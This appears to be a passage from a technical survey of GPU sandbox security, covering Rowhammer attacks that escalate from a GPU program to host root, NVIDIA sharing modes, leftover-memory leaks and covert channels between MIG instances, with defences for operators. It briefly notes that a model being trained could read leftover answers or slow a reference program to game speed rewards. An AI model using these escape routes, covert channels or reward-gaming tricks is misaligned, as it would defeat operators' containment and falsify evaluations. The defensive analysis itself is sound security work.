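Researchers first reported Rowhammer publicly in 2014, in the main memory of ordinary computers. GPUs were harder to attack because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows, and because a memory access takes about five times as long as on a CPU, according to Hu and colleagues. But a GPU can make many accesses at once, which makes up for the delay.

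*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first bit flips on a discrete GPU (one separate from the CPU). The researchers found eight flips across four memory banks of an A6000. By flipping bits in machine-learning models, they lowered the models' accuracy by up to 80%.

### From 16 flips per gigabyte to 377,000

In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three stronger attacks: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and *GeForge* (by Wan, Guo and colleagues). A fifth, GPUThor, followed in November from the University of Toronto group that also developed GPUHammer and GPUBreach. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of bit flips that all five attacks produced.

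| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB | Furthest result on the host | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | None | Not relevant |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Privilege escalation | Off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Root shell | On |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Read and write access to all memory | Off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Root, even with error correction on | On or off, depending on the method |

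The highest rate is not far below the 550,000 flips per GB that researchers have reached on DDR4, a common type of main memory. But GPUThor's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer exaggerates how much the technique itself improved, because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When the Toronto group ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

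Flip rates also vary widely between individual cards. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips on 16 of them. The rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per GB, with an average of 1,032. The 758 in the table is the result for one card.

Earlier attacks mostly accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. Repeating accesses to the damaging rows did not help much, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues worked out when the GPU does not merge requests and how often the memory's built-in defence acts. This let them access the damaging rows 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had.

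Deleting sandboxes after a short time protects less against GPUThor than against GPUHammer, because GPUThor's attack is faster. With error correction off, GPUHammer's method took 21.9 hours on the A6000 to find a suitable flip and use it to take control of GPU memory. GPUThor took 1.1 minutes on that card and no more than 1.2 minutes on any of the four cards. GPUHammer's method took more than four hours on the A4000 and A4500, and 6.9 minutes on the A5000. Deleting each sandbox after an hour would therefore have stopped GPUHammer's method on three of the four cards, but would not have stopped GPUThor on any of them.

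### Why GPU page tables are the target

A bit flip in a GPU page table can do much more than one in another tenant's data, which changes a number, usually one the attacker did not choose. Changing one bit of the physical address in a page table entry redirects the program's memory accesses to a different location.

The attacker tries to make the altered entry lead to another of the attacker's own page tables. The GPU program can then edit that table like ordinary data and give itself access to any part of GPU memory. Since an entry can also point to host memory, the attacker can try to reach the host in the same way.

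First, the attacker must get a page table into a row with a known weak bit, next to rows that the GPU program can use. The driver normally keeps page tables away from program data. Lin and colleagues found in GPUBreach that the driver allocates page tables in 2 MB regions and, once the first region is full, takes new ones from the same pool as program data.

With the driver's usual large pages, filling a region takes about 256 GB of data, which is more than NVIDIA's B200 can hold. Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) can use much smaller pages, which reduces this to about 1 GB. UVM also lets the attacker detect a new region from a delay, because creating one when GPU memory is full forces the driver to move a page to the host.

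On their A6000, Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them in useful positions. The search took about three hours per useful flip. After that, the program gained control of GPU memory in 17 seconds on average.

They then used that control to attack other programs on the GPU. One target was a key exchange using cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography. The attack recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges, although the key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond each time. They also copied the weights of large language models and identified each model's family.

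In another test, the researchers changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The paper calls this attack stealthy because users cannot inspect the code in GPU memory. Users could not see the cause, but they would notice that something was wrong if they checked the models' answers.

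### How GPUBreach reaches the host

With the IOMMU off, an attacker who controls the GPU page tables can direct the GPU to any part of the host's memory. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it attacks the driver through memory that the GPU is supposed to use.

The driver and the GPU exchange messages through shared buffers in host memory. Normally, only privileged parts of the GPU, such as the GPU System Processor (GSP), write to these buffers, so the driver trusted their contents. Once attackers control the GPU page tables, their own GPU program can write to the buffers too.

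Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from these buffers without checking them. Some of the values determined how much data to copy or which array element to use. In a few cases, NVIDIA's programmers had written a check, but only for debugging, and the released driver doesn't include it.

In the main attack, the GPU program altered a message from the GSP so that it appeared too long for the driver's internal buffer. The driver copied it anyway and overwrote the memory after the buffer, including pointers that it used soon afterwards. This let the attacker write a chosen value to a chosen address in the operating-system kernel's memory. The group used this to change the record of which user their process ran as, and opened a root shell. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, but the host kept running.

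The IOMMU worked as designed throughout. It checks where a device writes but cannot check whether the contents are safe for the driver to use.

The false message also bypasses the usual sandbox controls, because it reaches the driver by DMA and not through an ioctl. A seccomp filter would not detect it. gVisor's nvproxy probably would not either, because it checks the commands a program sends to the driver but not the GPU's replies. The GPUBreach paper does not test gVisor, so this is an inference from how the two systems work.

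The group demonstrated the host part of the attack on more GPUs than the flips. The host part worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server GPU, where the group simulated the flips because it could not produce real ones. The conference's reviewers noted that the group had demonstrated real flips and a complete attack on only one GPU.

### What GPUBreach needs

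The table shows the settings that Lin and colleagues considered.

| Setting | Does GPUBreach work? |
|---|---|
| Error-correcting code (ECC) | Only with ECC off |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Only with UVM available |
| IOMMU | With it on or off |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs several processes on one GPU at once | With it on or off |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which partitions the GPU in hardware | Unknown with MIG on |
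| Confidential computing, which protects a workload even from the host | Unknown with it on |

The paper's table lists the opposite for UVM, but this looks like a mistake. The text clearly says that the attack needs UVM's small pages, and the method would make no sense without them.

UVM is available in most GPU sandboxes, and ECC is often off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC disabled by default.

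The attack also depends on knowing where the operating-system kernel keeps certain data. Linux randomises these addresses, so the attack needs more than GPU access alone. The group assumed that an attacker could learn the addresses through other known side channels. This is reasonable for a capable attacker, although a well-configured sandbox might make the addresses harder to learn.

### What GDDRHammer and GeForge did to the host

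With GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues reached host memory more directly, by editing a GPU page table to point to it. The attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, using a bit flip they had found beforehand.

The GPUBreach paper claims the first system-wide privilege escalation by Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, but the GPUThor paper also credits GDDRHammer and GeForge with privilege escalation. The GDDRHammer paper reports that the GPU program gained read and write access to all of the host's memory. The researchers demonstrated this by reading and overwriting another process's secret. They did not open a root shell, but anyone with that much access could get one.

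The more important difference is that GDDRHammer and GeForge require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). An operator who has never changed that setting may be exposed to these simpler attacks.

GDDRHammer also shows that disabling UVM is not a dependable defence. Hu and colleagues filled the page tables by mapping the same memory at many addresses instead of using small pages. The GPUBreach group had tried something similar, but its program crashed before creating enough page tables. The two groups used different driver versions, which may explain the different results.

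GeForge attacks the page directory, the level above the page tables, which records where those tables are. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers produced 202 bit flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060. The RTX 3060 result means the problem extends to consumer cards, which some smaller operators use.

### Getting past error correction

Until GPUThor, turning on ECC stopped all these attacks. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect or repair errors. Lin and colleagues concluded from its behaviour under attack that NVIDIA's version on these cards protects each 16-byte block with one extra byte. It can repair one flipped bit in a block, but if two bits flip, it can only detect the error.

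Three bit flips in a block can defeat ECC, because they can look the same as a single flip elsewhere in that block. ECC then changes a fourth bit, which was correct, and reports that it has repaired the error.

Earlier attacks produced so few flips that two were unlikely to occur in the same block. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips across four banks on each of the four cards. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

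Lin and colleagues could test GPUThor against ECC only on their own A6000, because their cloud provider did not let customers turn ECC on. On that card, GPUThor caused 94 double flips that ECC detected and one triple flip that it did not. The triple flip and 26 of the double flips were in positions that would let an attacker redirect a page table entry. The group used both kinds of flip to gain root access on the host.

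The triple flip was more powerful because ECC reported a successful repair, so the GPU kept running normally and the attacker had plenty of time. The group could then attack the driver with GPUBreach, which works even when the IOMMU is on.

After a double flip, the GPU detects the error and shuts down every program running on it. The shutdown takes up to 10 milliseconds, and until then GPU programs can still use the corrupted page table. The group prepared the second page table in advance so that the program could edit it as soon as the flip occurred. The program then overwrote the attacker's user record in host memory in less than a millisecond, and the attacker's process remained root after the GPU crashed. There was not enough time for the longer attack on the driver, so this method works only when the IOMMU is off.

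The method that works with the IOMMU on therefore depends on one triple flip, found by testing four of one card's 384 banks. This is little evidence of how common such flips are, but the untested banks probably contain more, and the A5000 results suggest that some cards are more prone to flips.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, the whole page-table attack took about a minute. With ECC on, finding suitable flips took about four days, and gaining control of GPU memory then took less than two minutes. Few sandboxes run that long, but a card's weak bits stay the same from one sandbox to the next, so an attacker who keeps returning to the same GPU could probably spread the search over many sessions.

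### Crashing the GPU on purpose

An attacker who only wants to disrupt service can use any double bit flip, not just one in a page table. On these cards, the resulting error stops every program and makes the GPU unusable until it is reset.

With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an average of 23.5 fatal errors in a day of hammering, or one every 1.02 hours. Lin and colleagues took a typical recovery time of 0.3 hours from an earlier study of GPU failures. Each cycle therefore consists of 1.02 hours of work and 0.3 hours of recovery:

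0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7% downtime

This is about 5.5 hours a day. The group estimates that the A5000 would have a fatal error every 20 minutes, for which the same calculation gives about 47%. Both figures assume the attacker can start again after every reset. An operator who blocks a customer after the first suspicious crash would lose only about 18 minutes, plus any unsaved work of other tenants.

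Repeated errors can also use up the card's spare memory rows. Each bank has eight, and after each fatal error the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the GPU eligible for replacement as defective, and the A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. The paper presents this as a way for dishonest owners to get free replacements, but a hostile tenant could presumably do the same to an operator's GPUs.

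Server GPUs from the A100 onward can limit the effects of a fatal error to the program that encountered it. This would protect other tenants from most of the disruption, but it would not help against triple flips, which ECC does not recognise as fatal.

### Which GPUs are affected

The A100, H100 and B200 GPUs in the agent experiments described at the start use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not GDDR6. None of the Rowhammer attacks described here has produced bit flips on a GPU with HBM. GPUThor failed on the A30, which has HBM2, and on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, a variant of GDDR6. It also failed on the newer Ada workstation cards and on the L4 and L40 server GPUs. Hu and colleagues found no flips on any of eight Ada cards.

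The appendix of the GPUThor paper lists two cards from the older Ampere generation with GDDR6 that had no bit flips, the RTX 3080 Mobile and the A10, although the main text gives the impression that all such cards are vulnerable. These two might differ because their memory comes from other manufacturers or has different built-in defences.

These negative results are encouraging but limited. The GPUThor group searched only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using access patterns it had developed for the vulnerable ones. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 memory, so HBM is not inherently immune. The number of flips on the A6000 rose from 16 to more than 114,000 per GB in little over a year, so attacks that fail on other cards today may later succeed.

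For now, operators running sandboxes on A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 cards should treat Rowhammer as a practical threat. On HBM cards, driver flaws are a more pressing concern than Rowhammer.

### NVIDIA's notices

NVIDIA published a security notice about Rowhammer in July 2025, after GPUHammer, and recommended ECC as the main defence. According to the GPUBreach paper, the notice indicates that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Researchers have not managed to attack all of these generations.

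The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update the notice. The group also informed Google, which paid it a $600 reward. Hu and colleagues received the same advice as before, to make sure ECC is on.

On 29 April 2026, Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor, an attack that works even on systems that follow that advice. NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private until 25 August 2026, when it planned to release a security notice. Operators who based their policy on the 2025 notice should review that policy, especially if they turned on ECC but left the IOMMU off.

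### Defences

Operators of vulnerable cards can turn on the IOMMU and ECC immediately. The IOMMU blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-flip method from reaching the host. ECC stops the attacks that rely on single flips, but it uses 6.25% of GPU memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. With both on, only the triple-flip method remains, and it is the hardest of those demonstrated.

Operators can also watch for signs of an attack. With ECC on, hammering produces many repaired errors, which the GPU counts, and some fatal errors, which cause it to replace rows. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and triple flips do not cause the GPU to replace a row. Attackers can also use the counter to learn when a flip has occurred, because an unprivileged program can read it. Hiding the counter from the sandbox would not prevent this, because a GPU program also takes measurably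 longer when ECC repairs an error.

Changing NVIDIA's driver would do the most to protect the host. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy each message into private memory and check it before use. With the IOMMU on, this would close the only route to the host that these papers demonstrate, though it would not prevent bit flips or protect other tenants' data on the GPU. NVIDIA would have to apply the checks throughout the driver, since the group found dozens of unsafe places and used only one to get a root shell.

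NVIDIA could also make the page tables harder to attack by keeping them physically separate from program data. Hu and colleagues warn that this separation has to follow the chip's real layout. They found that physically adjacent rows can be as many as 15 rows apart in address order, so a simple gap between address ranges may not be enough. The driver could also place page tables at random. Restricting small pages would make GPUBreach need 16 to 256 times as much memory, but some transfers between the CPU and GPU could then take up to 256 times as long.

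More complete defences would probably require new hardware. A GPU could store a cryptographic check value with its page tables and reject any entry that had changed, however many bits had flipped. Memory chips could count the accesses to each row and refresh neighbouring rows before the count reaches a dangerous level. Stronger ECC would also help, but it would use more memory and bandwidth, and attackers have already overcome ECC on several kinds of main memory.

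### If the driver runs in a guest

A virtual machine does not prevent the bit flips. GPUThor reports flips on rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 GPUs in cloud experiments run inside virtual machines. But neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor reports an escape from a guest to its host, so what follows is inferred from how the attacks and passthrough work.

With passthrough, the driver that trusts the GPU's messages runs in the guest, so a false message would give the attacker root in the guest, not on the host. The attacker would need another flaw to escape the guest, just as after an ordinary attack on the driver.

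The attack might be easier inside the guest. The GPU can usually reach all of the guest's memory, so a guest without a virtual IOMMU is about as exposed as a physical machine with its IOMMU off. GDDRHammer's direct route and GPUThor's double-flip method should both work against it. This matters most if the operator relies on ordinary user accounts inside the guest to protect credentials or separate several sandboxes. An attacker who already controls the guest's operating-system kernel gains little from Rowhammer, because they can change the GPU page tables through the driver.

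Damage to the GPU could still affect the host. The 0.3-hour recovery time in the downtime calculation is for resetting a whole machine, which would interrupt every guest on it. Memory rows that the GPU has retired also stay retired for the next customer.

Sharing one GPU between several virtual machines would weaken the protection. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, the guests' data and page tables may occupy the same memory chips, so a bit flip caused by one guest might affect another. The manager program on the host might also trust data from the GPU as readily as the ordinary driver did. GPUBreach tested neither possibility. It reports that its method does not work where vGPU disables UVM, which happens when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, but GDDRHammer's method does not depend on UVM.

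## Sharing one GPU between tenants

Giving every sandbox its own GPU wastes much of the hardware. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to GPU memory growing quickly, from 80 GB on an H100 to hundreds of gigabytes on newer models, while many AI jobs are small or arrive in bursts. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives the example of speech models that each occupy a whole GPU but use only a fraction of its memory. Agents also leave GPUs idle, as noted earlier.

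NVIDIA offers four main ways to share a GPU. None lets one program directly read another's memory, but they differ greatly in what happens when a program crashes or uses too much of the GPU.

### Time-slicing, MPS, MIG and vGPU

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. Each process has its own GPU context, which holds its address space and memory allocations. GPUHammer (Lin et al.) gives 250 milliseconds as the default turn in common Kubernetes set-ups. A program's data can stay in GPU memory while other programs run.

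Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several processes on a GPU at once, so one can use compute units that another leaves idle. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service*, the processes are clients of a server process that provides their shared connection to the GPU.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains that each instance has its own path through the memory system, including cache banks and memory controllers. An operator can subdivide an instance's compute units, but the parts share the instance's memory and lose much of this separation.

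vGPU shares a GPU between virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a time-sliced version, in which each virtual machine has a fixed amount of memory but takes turns on the compute units, and a MIG-backed version, in which each has its own MIG instance. On two Blackwell server cards, several virtual machines can also take turns within one instance.

The table combines information from NVIDIA's pages on these modes, including *Concepts* and *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. The last column covers time-sliced vGPU. MIG-backed vGPU separates the hardware as MIG does and also gives each guest its own driver.

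| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | Time-sliced vGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tenants run | In turns | At the same time | At the same time | In turns |
| Address space | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Memory capacity | Shared | Shared, with optional limits | Reserved | Reserved |
| Compute units | Shared in turns | Shared, with optional limits or partitions | Reserved | Shared in turns |
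| Caches and memory bandwidth | Shared | Shared | Reserved | Shared |
| Faults | No isolation promised | Spread to other clients, with partial isolation in one mode | Isolated | Isolated |
| Kernel-mode driver | Shared | Shared | Shared between containers | One per guest, plus a shared manager on the host |
| Maximum per GPU | No fixed limit | 60 client contexts by default | 7 instances | Depends on the GPU and settings |

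NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent in places. *Concepts* still gives a limit of 48 for MPS and says it has no error isolation, while newer pages give 60 and describe partial isolation. The time-slicing page says there is "no memory or fault-isolation" between tenants, but *Concepts* says that every GPU context has a distinct address space and fault isolation. The time-slicing warning probably refers to the lack of hardware partitions and memory limits. A program normally cannot read another tenant's data but can use up the memory that tenant needs.

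A tenant can also take more than its share of a time-sliced GPU, because the GPU divides time equally between processes, not tenants. If one sandbox runs nine busy processes and another runs one, the first gets about 90% of the time.

Stronger separation does not necessarily reduce throughput. In NVIDIA's test of speech models on an A100, MIG handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU and time-slicing about 0.76. MIG's main drawback is inflexibility, because it offers only a few fixed partition sizes and the operator has to stop the running jobs before changing the partitions.

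### Memory protection and error isolation in MPS

NVIDIA distinguishes memory protection, which stops one program from reading or changing another's memory, from error isolation, which stops a fault in one program from ending the others. MPS has memory protection on Volta (2017) and later GPUs. On older GPUs, a GPU program that wrote outside its own memory could change another program's data without causing an error, according to an earlier version of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*.

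Error isolation in MPS remains limited. NVIDIA's current *When to Use MPS* says that the server reports a fatal fault to every client on the affected GPU, and all of them have to exit. If one of those clients also uses a second GPU, the clients there have to exit too. The server accepts no new clients on these GPUs until the old ones have exited, so a hostile client that refused to exit could presumably keep a GPU out of service until the operator killed the client.

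Liu and colleagues traced why a fatal fault in one client of NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) also stops the others. Without MPS, each process has its own scheduling group on the GPU, and after a fatal fault the firmware removes only the affected group. MPS puts all its clients' computing work in one group, so the firmware removes all of it. When a compute unit reports an error such as an illegal instruction, the report also does not identify which client caused it.

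Researchers identified 14 kinds of fault that a user's program could trigger, two of them only through a debugging interface. Twelve ended every client's work. The other two occur in the GPU's copy engine, where each client has its own group.

Many of these faults come from ordinary programming errors, such as accessing memory out of bounds or using a misaligned address. A model that is learning to write GPU programs will make these errors often, so standard MPS is a poor choice for sandboxes that run such programs, even without an attacker.

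Sandboxes often enforce time limits by killing the process, but NVIDIA warns that killing an MPS client with unfinished GPU work can hang other clients or corrupt their results. The operator then has to restart the MPS server and all its clients. Operators can avoid this by running an MPS command that safely ends the client's GPU work before killing the process. For a client in a container, the command needs the client's process ID on the host, not the one inside the container.

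According to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, driver release 610 adds partial error isolation for MPS clients in static partitions. Each partition has exclusive use of some compute units, so the driver can tell which partition caused an error in one of them. But clients cannot borrow idle units from other partitions, and such borrowing was much of the reason to use MPS.

Liu and colleagues developed an alternative that keeps the compute units shared. They changed the open-source managed-memory module to redirect invalid accesses to a dummy page while the system safely ends the faulty client. The change contained all the memory faults they tested, and a language model running alongside the faulty program showed no visible slowdown. They cite a study of H100 GPUs in which such memory faults made up 94% of reported faults.

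The research software cannot isolate errors in the compute units, because NVIDIA's closed firmware handles them. Instead, it keeps a standby process outside MPS, which let a language model resume after 355 milliseconds. Operators cannot assume that NVIDIA's own driver has either protection.

By default, an NVIDIA Multi-Process Service (MPS) server accepts clients from only one Linux user at a time. An optional mode lets several users share a server, but NVIDIA tells operators to use it only if they can safely disregard isolation between those users. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* likewise recommends MPS for cooperating workloads.

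### What a crash does in the other modes

With time-slicing, an ordinary fault in a GPU program should end only the process that caused it. NVIDIA does not promise this on its time-slicing page, but Liu and colleagues' recovery system relies on it. After a crash, the system temporarily runs the programs in separate contexts so that another fault from the same program does not affect the rest.

NVIDIA says that an application failure in one MIG instance does not affect applications in the others. It also claims strong hardware fault isolation for both time-sliced and MIG-backed vGPU, although it rated the MIG-backed version higher in an older brief.

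No sharing mode protects tenants from failures that affect the whole GPU and require a full reset, such as overheating. On vulnerable cards, an attacker can use the bit flips described earlier to cause some hardware errors.

The driver is another shared point of failure, because containers on different MIG instances use the same kernel-mode driver on the host. A flaw like the one Quarkslab found, which left the driver's locks held after a crash, would probably stop new GPU work in all of those containers. With vGPU, the same crash should affect only one guest, unless the flaw is in the vGPU manager.

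### Data left for the next program

Separate address spaces do not keep data private if the GPU reassigns memory from one program to another without clearing it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the best-known case, CVE-2023-4969. The flaw affects local memory, a small, fast memory in each compute unit where GPU programs keep values they will soon reuse.

Affected GPUs did not clear local memory between programs, so an attacker could run a GPU program that read whatever the previous program had left there. The attack required no special privileges and worked between Docker containers.

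On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the attacker's GPU program recovered about 5.5 MB, which is all of the card's local memory (84 compute units with 64 KB each). The victim was running a language model with seven billion parameters and about 33 layers, so at 5.5 MB per layer, the attacker could recover about 181 MB per query.

Trail of Bits used this data to reconstruct the model's answers. The leaked weights were enough to identify the model, which was publicly available, so the attacker could download the full weights. The input to the model's last layer took up only about 4 KB and fitted in local memory, so the attacker could copy it and calculate the output. Some words in the reconstructed text were missing, repeated or wrong, but the answer was still clear.

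In the demonstration, the attacker had to be using the GPU at the same time as the victim. Trail of Bits also replaced one routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a version that used local memory in a more typical way, so the result does not show that unmodified llama.cpp leaked its answers this easily.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google also found it on some Imagination GPUs. The tests found no leak on NVIDIA, Intel or Arm GPUs, and NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that the leak did not affect theirs. NVIDIA may have benefited from earlier academic work, which found that its GPUs leaked data between processes through several kinds of memory, including local memory.

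### Fixes and newer findings

After a program finishes, the GPU has to clear local memory before it starts any other program. Some AMD drivers already cleared it with a separate GPU program that ran after the user's program, but an attacker's program could run between the two and read the data.

Apple included fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable in January 2024. Qualcomm released a firmware fix for some devices, and Imagination fixed the problem in its December 2023 software release.

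AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* bulletin describes a new operating mode that prevents processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default because it can reduce performance, so an administrator has to enable it after updating the driver. AMD began releasing these driver updates in May 2024. For virtual machines sharing an MI210, one of AMD's data-centre GPUs, the bulletin lists a fix from June 2025, 17 months after the public disclosure.

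*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, describes a step that erases sensitive data from GPU memory before another user receives the GPU.

But clearing GPU memory does not remove copies of a tenant's data elsewhere. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined software for running language models on consumer hardware and recovered prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants. The prompts were in the host's memory and remained there even when the software moved part of the model's work to an NVIDIA GPU. In one test, all 16 planted marker strings were still recoverable after two more requests to the same server process.

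None of the four sharing modes would prevent this, because they separate tenants on the GPU but not inside a server process. Operators could avoid much of the problem by giving each tenant a new sandbox with its own server process.

### Which sandboxes can use which mode

Ordinary containers can use time-slicing, MPS or MIG, but with all three they still share the host's kernel-mode driver. vGPU requires a virtual machine, although the tenant can run containers inside it.

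gVisor has fewer options. As described earlier, it does not expose the device files that control MIG, and Google advises against time-slicing between its sandboxes. gVisor's guide does not mention MPS, which would also require the sandbox to communicate with a server process outside it.

A virtual machine with its own passed-through GPU can share it between tenants through time-slicing, MIG or, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service in Kubernetes*, MPS. These tenants are programs or containers inside one guest, so they share its driver. To divide a GPU between several virtual machines, the operator needs vGPU, which Fly.io could not get to work with its microVMs.

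Hardware can also limit the choice. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU with an Arm processor. NVIDIA does not support vGPU on Arm, so the strongest separation available between tenants on one GH200 is to give each container its own MIG instance, with all the containers sharing one driver. The study also found timing leaks between the instances.

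Of the four modes, MIG-backed vGPU best separates tenants who do not trust one another, because each has reserved hardware and its own driver. The tenants still share the host's vGPU manager, which remains a risk.

### Many sandboxes of one organisation

An organisation may also share a GPU only between its own sandboxes, for example while training a model to write GPU programs. Secrecy then matters less because the organisation owns all the data, but leftover data could still help a model cheat. If a test runs the reference solution on the same GPU, the correct answer might remain in memory that the model's program can read.

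Faults matter just as much when the tenants are experiments run by the same training system as when they are strangers. Under MPS, one faulty program can end dozens of other experiments, and the training system may wrongly record that the code being tested in them failed. An attacker who takes over the shared driver through one sandbox can reach all the others.

Interference is a particular problem when the organisation rewards a model for writing fast GPU programs. Another sandbox's use of the caches or memory bandwidth can make a fast program look slow, and a model might learn to slow down the reference program that its own program is timed against. MIG reduces this risk by reserving a share of those resources for each instance. Running one program at a time on a whole GPU is safer still for the final speed measurements.

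## Side channels and covert channels between tenants

Tenants who cannot read each other's memory may still learn about each other from timing. Two programs that use the same part of a GPU can slow each other down, and each can detect the slowdown by timing its own work. A side channel lets one program learn about another without its cooperation. A covert channel lets a program in one sandbox deliberately send data to a program in another, across a boundary meant to keep them apart. Researchers have built both kinds between virtual machines and between hardware partitions created with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

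### How contention carries information

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose two tenants, a spy and a victim, share a cache, and one section of it has room for eight items. The spy fills that section by reading eight items of its own, then waits. If the victim uses the section, the cache discards some of the spy's items to make room. The spy later reads its items again and times each read. A slow read means that the victim used the section. By repeating this across many sections, the spy builds a record of activity that often differs between programs.

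Two cooperating programs can communicate through a shared section of the GPU's cache, because one program's use of it slows the other's reads. The sender uses the section to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, and the receiver times its own reads to tell which was sent. Neither program touches the other's data or makes an unusual system call, so a sandbox's filters have nothing to block.

Contention is easiest to exploit when both programs run on the same compute unit. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) demonstrates, on the V100, A100 and H100, covert channels in the hardware that loads data into a compute unit. Their usable data rate rises with each generation, partly because newer GPUs have more compute units, so more pairs of programs can communicate in parallel.

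MIG should prevent these channels, because each instance has its own compute units, cache banks and memory controllers. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which studied attacks between GPUs, cited MIG as an example of how partitioning could stop them.

MIG largely isolates instances from one another in the main cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activity in one instance of an H100 could displace data that another instance had cached. Ordinary reads and writes never did. When a program closed its GPU context, the cache of every instance was emptied, but programs do this too rarely for it to help a spy much.

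However, MIG instances still share some parts of the machine. The attacks on MIG use these parts, or operations that affect all the instances at once.

### PAGE404: counters and page moves on the GH200

On NVIDIA's GH200, the CPU and the GPU can use each other's memory directly. If a GPU program keeps reading a page in host memory, the system moves the page to GPU memory, where access is faster. In PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that MIG instances share both the hardware counters that determine when to move a page and the driver code that moves it.

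The GPU has 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. Each one counts the GPU's accesses to a 2 MB region of host memory. When a count reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the program accessed most recently. If a program needs a counter and the set is full, the GPU reassigns one from another region, and that region's count is lost.

To read one bit from the covert channel, the receiver accesses one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few accesses. If the sender was idle during the pause, the page moves and becomes faster to read, which the receiver records as a 0. If the sender used enough memory to take over the counters in that set, the page stays where it is, and the receiver records a 1. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets at once raised the speed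 to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

The other channel uses delays in the driver. Requests to move pages wait in the same queue as page faults, and the driver may also have to wait for locks that other memory operations hold. The sender transmits each bit by either keeping the driver busy or leaving it alone, and the receiver reads the bit by measuring how long its own page takes to move. The channel carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the sender could not reliably control how busy the driver was.

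Neither channel requires administrator privileges. The researchers modified NVIDIA's driver to work out how the counters are organised, but an attacker who knows their organisation can use the unmodified driver.

### How much data gets through

The raw rate overstates what a covert channel can carry. The receiver does not know which bits are wrong, so the sender has to spend part of the message on correcting errors. The most that can get through is the channel's capacity:

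C = R(1 − H(p))

R is the raw rate, p is the error rate, and H is binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about each bit:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no errors, H is 0 and every bit is useful. With an error rate of 50%, H is 1 and nothing gets through, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. For the counter channel in PAGE404:

H(0.015) ≈ 0.112

C ≈ 8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bits per second

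This is about 3.4 MB an hour. The same calculation gives about 11,000 bits per second with two sets of counters, and about 6,100 bits per second for the driver channel when it works.

These figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that each error flips a bit, independently of other errors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also counted missing and extra bits, which are harder to correct because they shift the position of every bit that follows.

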